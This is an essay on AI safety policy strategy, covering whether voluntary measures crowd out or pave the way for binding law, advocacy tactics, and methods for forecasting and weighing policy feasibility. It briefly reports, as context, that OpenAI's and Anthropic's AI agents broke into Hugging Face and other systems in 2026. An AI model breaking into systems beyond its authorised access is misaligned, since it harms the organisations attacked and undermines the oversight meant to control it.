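The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. In their earlier working paper, *Does private regulation preempt public regulation?* (2017), Malhotra and his colleagues reported the effect only when nearly all companies had joined. This gives an industry a reason to recruit its most reluctant members before a legislature acts. In an article for the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019), Malhotra explains that companies may use such programmes to suggest that they are solving the problem and that costly regulation is unnecessary.

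A voluntary programme can sometimes save the expense of a law. In the economic model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays. A delay of a few years might be acceptable for a rule on packaging, but it would be harder to accept for frontier models, which can change greatly in that time.

An easy measure can crowd out a stronger one at first and still lead to it later. The experiments measure what people want within minutes of hearing about an easy measure, while sequencing depends on the capacity the measure builds over years. For example, a voluntary testing scheme could weaken demand for a law this year but train the people who make a law workable five years later.

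### Should AI safety advocates ask for less or more?

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while they build the ability to regulate well. They start from four assumptions:

- AI might transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, and within ten years.
- Nobody can say what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them.
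- Governments will have to oversee them eventually.
- Building the capacity to do so takes years.

Winter and Bullock's proposals include reports to government, published safety information, protection for whistleblowers, more government testing and better pay for technical staff, with independent audits to follow. The plan is "radical" in its scale, since governments would spend almost without limit on preparation, even on measures with a 95% chance of achieving nothing.

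They oppose strict rules now mainly because legislators are bad at predicting technology. For example, the personal computer soon made a 1992 US law on home taping mostly obsolete. But they suggest "if-then" rules, which take effect only if a specified event occurs. For instance, a law could require a developer to delay a model if tests showed that it could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Such a rule would reduce the risk that easy measures take the place of strict ones, because legislators would adopt both together.

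Winter and Bullock advise people who want stricter rules to support the essay's proposals anyway and keep campaigning for more. This advice is reasonable if easy measures don't reduce demand for strict ones, but the crowding-out experiments suggest that they may. The essay also doesn't specify how much evidence should move a government from preparing to regulating. Three months after it was published, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and readers of the essay could disagree about whether the attack is a signal to regulate or a reason to keep gathering information.

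Leicht also wants to build institutions first, but he is more worried about political backlash. In December 2024, he doubted that two years of campaigning had made a comprehensive safety law by 2028 much more likely. He warned that the opponents of SB 1047 now knew one another and could organise faster next time. The launch of Leading the Future, the industry's main election group, in August 2025 fits his warning.

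Leicht wrote *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* after US Vice President JD Vance dismissed AI safety at a Paris summit in early 2025. He urges advocates to avoid quick victories that would tie them to unpopular causes, such as broad state AI bills or campaigns against data centres. He also thinks that calling the same proposals "security" will fool nobody, and that advocates who want Republican support have to give up some of their demands.

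Other campaigners draw the opposite lesson from SB 1047. They see it as a moderate bill that developers fought anyway, so they think advocates gain little by asking for less. They want to make a pause in AI development a respectable position. Even if no government adopted a pause, audits might then look like a compromise. They also want a mass movement, and accuse AI safety groups of having barely tried to build one.

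SB 53, California's weaker successor to SB 1047, gives each side some support. Asking for less persuaded the governor to sign the bill, though it did not win over the trade associations.

In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone thinks the field can pursue several approaches at once. She suggests that some groups try to raise political interest while others look for measures that also serve a government's existing goals, such as preparing for cyberattacks on essential services. She also suggests drafting rules that cannot pass yet, so that they are ready if an incident increases political support for them. The FRONTIER Act is a good example of this last approach, since its sponsors published a first draft five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

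Dividing the work like this could go wrong if the groups attack each other in public. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) warns that policymakers may treat a divided field as a set of rival interest groups. This warning concerned people focused on AI's present harms and those focused on its long-term risks, but it applies equally to supporters of audits and supporters of a pause. The paper contrasts nanotechnology researchers who quarrelled with each other in the early 2000s with scientists who agreed on concrete goals for limiting missile defences and helped prepare the way for a 1972 treaty.

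Stix and Maas recommend an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure for different reasons. Incident reporting could be such a measure. Supporters of gradual regulation might want the reports to help write better rules, while supporters of a pause might expect them to show that developers are losing control.

### Do radical groups help moderate ones?

Campaigners who want to shift the Overton window sometimes hope for a "radical flank effect", in which a radical group makes a moderate one more acceptable. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change. People supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, such as destroying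 property. The moderate group seemed less radical by comparison, although its behaviour was the same.

However, the effect came from the other group's tactics, not its goals. A peaceful call for a pause combines a radical goal with ordinary tactics, so the study gives little reason to expect that it would help moderates. The study also doesn't make a good case for radical tactics. The researchers measured support for a moderate group, not votes for a bill, and an attack on an AI company could hurt people and lead a government to treat every campaigner as a threat.

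A demand for a pause might still change what legislators consider reasonable in some other way. The FRONTIER Act gained co-sponsors in the autumn when Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar were calling for a ban on superintelligence, but the incidents and the election could explain the rise just as well.

### Which prediction fits the AI record?

| First step | What followed | Closest fit |
|---|---|---|
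| **Developers' voluntary safety plans** | California and New York passed laws in 2025 that require them | Sequencing |
| **California's disclosure law, SB 53** | Illinois included independent audits in its 2026 law | Sequencing |
| **Britain's safety institute** | No frontier AI law after three years | Crowding out, perhaps |
| **The White House accord of September 2026** | Stronger bills, none of them passed by early December | Too early to tell |
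| **A federal reporting rule proposed under President Biden** | The government abandoned it | Neither |
| **The National Science Foundation's safety grants** | The programme closed to new applicants | Neither |
| **Colorado's 2024 AI Act** | The state replaced it before it took effect | Neither |

The voluntary safety plans are the clearest case of one measure leading to a stronger one, because they made SB 53 easy for the leading developers to accept. But the law requires little beyond those plans, so they may have helped it pass and also helped keep it weak.

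Britain is harder to classify. Its institute let ministers lead on AI safety without passing a law, which is consistent with crowding out. But ministers had other reasons to hesitate, and might have avoided legislation even without an institute. If the institute's warning to Andy Burnham in November 2026 helps to bring about a law, Britain will look more like a case where an easy measure slowly led to a stronger one.

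Nearly all the leading American developers signed the accord, so it comes close to the condition under which Malhotra and his colleagues found the strongest effect. Even so, members of both parties proposed stronger bills within about ten weeks. The experiments tested voluntary programmes on their own, whereas the accord came during a series of AI break-ins and an election campaign.

Neither prediction accounts for the time an easy measure needs to build expertise or supporters. The reporting rule never got started. As Winter and Bullock describe it, about five companies would have had to email the Commerce Department every few months with information such as their safety test results. None of them objected to the basic idea during the consultation, but the rule disappeared after President Trump revoked the order behind it. Colorado also fits neither prediction, because the state began with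 the strict measure and then retreated.

The backlash against data centres fits none of the strategies. In April 2026, Winter and Bullock wrote that a moratorium on building them had no realistic chance of becoming law soon. By November, Texas had announced a halt to permits, and voters had sided against the industry in nearly every local ballot measure. These state and local actions went further than almost anything AI safety advocates had achieved, though they fell short of a national ban. They owed little to careful preparation or to calls for a pause.

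### How far does the climate evidence apply to AI?

Climate policy shows that early measures can create supporters for stricter ones, but this part of the evidence on sequencing applies least well to AI. Solar subsidies create manufacturers and installers who earn more when the rules on fossil fuels get stricter. Many scientists who receive AI safety grants have no such financial interest in whether developers need a licence, though they would benefit from more grants. Auditors are the closest equivalent to solar companies, because laws that require audits bring them customers. Audit requirements may therefore build more support for later rules than institutes or grants do. However, auditors could also lobby for paperwork that earns them fees without making models safer, much like the subsidised companies that Meckling and his colleagues warn about.

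Costs are also less certain to fall in AI safety. Solar panels became cheaper as manufacturers made more of them, and an old panel still produces electricity. A test that worked on last year's models may be useless on this year's, so an institute has to keep paying for new tests. There may also be much less time. Climate policy has developed over decades, while Winter and Bullock assume that transformative AI could arrive within a decade. Grist's *Want a global carbon price?* adds that support for green industry doesn't always lead to carbon pricing, and that the approach may not suit every political system.

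Easy measures may weaken voters' support for stronger ones less in AI policy than in climate policy. A carbon tax raises household bills, which gives people a reason to hope that a painless measure will be enough. Rules on frontier models mostly cost a few developers money, so voters have less to avoid. Ministers have more reason to prefer the easy measure, because developers lobby them. The experiments on voluntary programmes are probably a better guide to AI than the ones on nudges, because they concern regulation whose direct cost falls mostly on companies, as it does with AI, and because their participants included government officials.

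The nudge experiments suggest a simple precaution: telling people how little the easy measure will achieve. A government that opens an AI safety institute could say that the institute cannot stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Few ministers would want to say this about an institute they are launching, so campaigners would probably have to.

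## How can feasibility be estimated and weighed against effect?

A good estimate of the chance that a government will adopt an AI policy starts with how often similar proposals have succeeded, and is then adjusted for who can block the policy and how hard its supporters will push. Multiplying that chance by the chance that the policy lasts, and by the good it would do, gives a rough value for comparing policies. Nobody knows these inputs well for AI policy, and small changes in them can reverse the ranking.

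### Five methods

| | What it draws on | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Counting veto players** | Constitutions and party numbers | Identifies who can block a proposal | Gives no probability and misses informal influence |
| **Expert judgement** | Knowledge of the people involved | Can include private information | Many experts want the proposal to pass or fail |
| **Forecasts** | Probabilities for dated questions | Anyone can check them afterwards | A few results say little about a forecaster's skill |
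| **Records of similar bills** | Past outcomes | Give a realistic starting point | No past bill may be similar enough |
| **Simulation** | AI models playing politicians and companies | Can explore events that have not happened | The models may remember real outcomes |

Expert judgement can identify veto players that a count misses. Someone who knew Utah's Republican leaders, for example, might have foreseen that the White House could stop Doug Fiefia's bill.

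A forecast makes such a judgement easier to check. A forecaster might give a 15% chance that Congress will pass a federal law requiring outside audits by the end of 2027, rather than calling the law "unlikely". The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. This forecast would score about 0.02 if Congress passed no such law and 0.72 if it did.

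### What past bills can tell us

Only about 4% of 68,863 bills introduced in the US Congress between 2001 and 2015 became law, according to *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (Nay, 2016). AI-related bills have done no better. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI models predict policy outcomes, counted 558 such bills in Congress since 2015, of which 14 (2.5%) became law, although some of the others were still pending.

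When so few bills pass, a forecast can be accurate but useless. Someone who predicted that every bill in Nay's data would fail would be right 96% of the time but wrong about every bill that passed. *Predicting and Analyzing Law-Making in Kenya* (2020) reports a similar problem with its method, which scored 0.86 out of 1 at identifying bills that would fail but only 0.41 at identifying those that would pass.

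Nay trained a statistical model on bills from earlier Congresses and used it to predict which bills would pass in the next one. He measured how reliably it ranked bills that passed above bills that failed, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When a bill was introduced, facts such as the sponsor's party and the number of co-sponsors predicted passage better (0.83) than the bill's text (0.76). With the latest version of each bill, the text predicted better than those facts (0.93 against 0.87), and using both gave 0.96. Part of this improvement is unsurprising, because a bill that legislators have rewritten has usually made some progress already.

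Forecasters can also look at one stage of the legislative process at a time. *How Predictable is Your State?* (2018) estimates whether a bill in a US state legislature will get through committee and reach the floor. Supporters can use such estimates to see where a bill is likely to stall.

The 4% rate probably understates the chances of a bill with a serious campaign behind it. In Nay's data, 87% of bills went no further than introduction, so their text never changed. Records of bills can also miss a policy that passes inside another bill. The bill that became the 2010 health care law began as a short measure on housing taxes for members of the armed forces. If Congress added AI incident reporting to the annual defence bill, the original AI bill would still count as a failure.

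### Why several hurdles matter

An AI bill might have to get through a committee, the House, the Senate, the president and a later vote on enforcement funding. If each step has a 70% chance and the steps are independent, the chance of clearing all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. To have an even chance overall, the bill would need about an 87% chance at every step.

Political steps are rarely independent. A public mood that helps a bill in the House will probably help it in the Senate too. Suppose the mood is equally likely to be good or bad, and each step has a 90% chance in a good mood and 50% in a bad one. The average for each step is still 70%, but the chance of clearing all five rises to about 31%. If the steps always succeeded or failed together, that chance would be 70%.

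Correlation between steps can also lower the overall chance of success. Letting stricter state AI laws stand may win Democratic votes in the House but make a Republican president less likely to sign. It is therefore more accurate to multiply the chance that the first step succeeds by the chance that the second succeeds if the first does, and so on.

Scholars have argued over this arithmetic since the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky used it to explain why government programmes stall after they become law. In their model, a federal programme needs so many approvals that it is surprising any succeed. Bowen (1982) allowed for repeated attempts and for steps that affect one another, and reached a much more optimistic conclusion. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, concluded that the original result depended on the model's assumptions and that the probabilities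 had no empirical basis.

Bowen's advice includes persistence, combining approvals, building a bandwagon and asking for less. In the example above, combining five independent approvals into three would raise the chance from 17% to 34%. Three attempts at 17% would give a 42% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent, but usually the same opponents return each time.

### Simulated politicians

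An appendix to *GPS-Bench* describes an earlier pilot that estimated feasibility by simulation. AI models played stakeholders such as politicians, voters, AI companies, national security agencies and research laboratories. Le and colleagues give each stakeholder a utility, a measure of how well a policy serves its aims:

U = α × re-election + β × party success + γ × economy + δ × national security + ε × AI safety

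The Greek letters are weights, and the weight on safety is usually not the largest. A politician who cares mostly about re-election may therefore oppose an effective safety law that would eliminate jobs at home. Each simulated stakeholder rates its position on a policy from −2 to +2 and reports how much AI matters to it at the time. A simulated government then weights these answers by each group's electoral power and estimates the chance of adoption. The table shows its estimates for two policies.

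| | Licence to train frontier models | Reporting of large training runs |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is a minor issue** | 8% | 18% |
| **After an attack on a power grid** | 82% | 82% |
| **High unemployment blamed on AI** | 72% | 72% |
| **Shrinking economy, with AI a source of growth** | 8% | 72% |
| **Before an election** | 18% | 62% |

It is plausible that a crisis would help both policies, and that a licence, which might slow growth, would do no better in a shrinking economy than when AI is a minor issue. It is less clear why a shrinking economy would raise the chance of a reporting rule from 18% to 72%. The 82% for a licence also looks high. By early December 2026, the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had not led to a federal law, although they did much less harm than an attack on a power grid might.

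The researchers also tested the pilot on 48 real decisions from 2023 to 2025, described without names or hints about the result. It was right on 37 (77%), including 95% of the clear cases and 66% of the hard ones. The marking was lenient for policies that governments had weakened or not yet decided on, because any estimate between 25% and 75% counted as correct.

One of the misses shows why it matters whether a law is kept, as well as whether it is adopted. The pilot gave a 35% chance to a pioneering state law against AI discrimination, apparently Colorado's 2024 act. The estimate counted as wrong because the state adopted the law. But Colorado replaced the act before it took effect, so a low estimate was reasonable if it also had to cover the chance of the law being kept.

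Le and colleagues call the estimates in the table scenarios, "not empirical predictions", and say a newer system has replaced the pilot. Their main worry is that the AI models may have learned the real outcomes during training. When the researchers reversed the incentives in five real cases, the predictions reversed too, which suggests that the models were not relying on recall alone but does not show that real politicians would respond the same way. A clean test needs bills that failed after a model's training ended, and the researchers found only three. They have saved 68 predictions to check after the current Congress ends in January 2027.

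Much of the newer system's apparent political insight may come from knowing which governments tend to adopt AI policies. Its main score for predicting adoption, which weights passed and failed policies equally, was 0.80 when it had only a description of the bill and 0.89 when it also had a list of earlier events. A simple rule that considered only where the policy was proposed scored 0.86.

### Measuring what a proposal emphasises

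Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, present a tool that measures how closely the text of an AI policy matches five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, competition, and industrial policy. They drew on 91 model policies and interviews with 24 experts, then tested the tool on another 883 documents. The tool can analyse policies at scale, but it does not estimate their feasibility.

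The tool splits each text into 200-word passages and compares their meaning with 31 descriptions, such as "incident reporting". It keeps the best match for each description and combines the matches into scores from 0 to 100. The EU AI Act, for example, scores about 61 for safety and security and 53 for national security. The two goals overlap so much that the 20 model policies on safety scored slightly higher on average for national security (54.7) than for safety (53.3).

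Carvão and colleagues warn that the scores show which subjects a text covers, not what it does about them. A bill that required safety tests and a bill that banned states from requiring them could both score highly for testing. The scores also do not measure whether a policy is effective or desirable. The tool could still help a forecaster find similar past bills, or check which subjects legislators dropped as they amended a bill.

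### Combining feasibility with effect

Small changes in probability matter when the stakes are large. Nay gives the example of the 2009 US stimulus bill, which cost $831 billion. Raising its chance of passing by ten percentage points would have raised expected spending by $83.1 billion.

Le and colleagues' pilot also multiplied each policy's chance of adoption by a score for effectiveness. A ban on AI voices in unsolicited phone calls scored 0.66 (0.82 × 0.8), and a licence for frontier models scored 0.06 (0.08 × 0.8). But the effectiveness score reflects whether a policy closes a particular gap, not how much harm it prevents. If the licence prevented more than about ten times as much harm as the ban on calls, it would be the better choice even with an 8% chance of adoption.

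A fairer comparison measures each policy's effect on a common scale. In the example below, every number is invented, and one unit is the effect of a successful research programme.

| Invented numbers | Chance of adoption | Chance of survival and enforcement, if adopted | Effect | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Research funding** | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.56 |
| **Safety institute** | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3 | 1.08 |
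| **Binding law** | 0.1 | 0.5 | 20 | 1.00 |

The institute ranks slightly ahead of the law. The law's value is its chance of adoption times 0.5 times 20, so the law would rank first if that chance exceeded about 11%. None of the five methods can reliably distinguish a 10% chance from an 11% one, so it is sensible to treat the two options as about equal.

The table also assumes that the policies do not affect each other. If an institute makes a law more likely, or substitutes for one, the ranking can change. Suppose that adopting the institute raises the law's chance from 10% to 15%. The institute has a 60% chance of adoption, so on average it adds three percentage points to the law's chance. That adds 0.3 to the institute's value, for a total of 1.38.

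Now suppose the institute reduces the law's chance of passing to zero. The average reduction is six percentage points, which lowers the institute's value by 0.6, to 0.48. The institute drops from first place to last, behind the law at 1.00 and research funding at 0.56. Supporters already campaigning for the law would then do better to add research funding than an institute.

The more likely the law is to pass, the more damage an institute does by ruling it out. In this example, an adopted institute is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, so it would do more harm than good if it ruled out a law with more than an 18% chance of passing.

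Drafters can also partly control a law's chance of adoption. Zeckhauser (1981), in *Preferred Policies When There is a Concern for Probability of Adoption*, argued that this chance depends on who gains, who loses and by how much. He examined ten environmental laws to see how phasing in a rule or attaching it to other legislation can spread the costs and benefits. In the invented example, a law with half the effect would be the better choice if it were more than twice as likely to be adopted.

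### Objections to the calculation

Critics can fairly say that a law's effect is too uncertain to multiply by its chance of adoption. The chance of adoption can't exceed 1, but an estimate of the effect could be wrong by a factor of ten. Le and colleagues cite a survey in which 2,778 AI researchers estimated the chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. The median answer was 5% and the average was 16%, so the estimated benefit of a law that removed a tenth of the risk would be about three times as large using the average as using the median.

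The calculation can still show how large an effect people would have to expect from the law to prefer it. With the other invented numbers unchanged, the law would need 21.6 times the effect of research funding to match the institute. Two people who disagree about the exact effect may agree that it is well above or below that figure, and if they don't, they at least know what they disagree about.

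Forecasts of failure can also fulfil themselves. If a respected forecaster gives a law a 5% chance, donors may spend their money elsewhere and legislators may decline to sponsor it. The law then fails partly because of the forecast. A forecaster can reduce this problem by estimating the law's chances both with and without a serious campaign. An increase from 2% to 12% would be a reason to campaign, while a single figure of 5% might lead supporters to give up. Optimistic forecasts can help a law in the same way, which gives campaigners a reason to exaggerate. A public record of past forecasts makes exaggeration easier to spot.

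The table also leaves out the effects of a failed attempt. A failed campaign uses up money and goodwill, and Leicht argues that the fight over SB 1047 left its opponents better organised. If a failed attempt did 0.5 units of harm, the law's 90% chance of failing would reduce its value from 1 to 0.55, just below research funding. But failure can also bring benefits. Governor Newsom commissioned the report that shaped SB 53 after he vetoed SB 1047. If a failed attempt did 0.5 units of good on balance, the law's value would rise to 1.45 and it would rank first.
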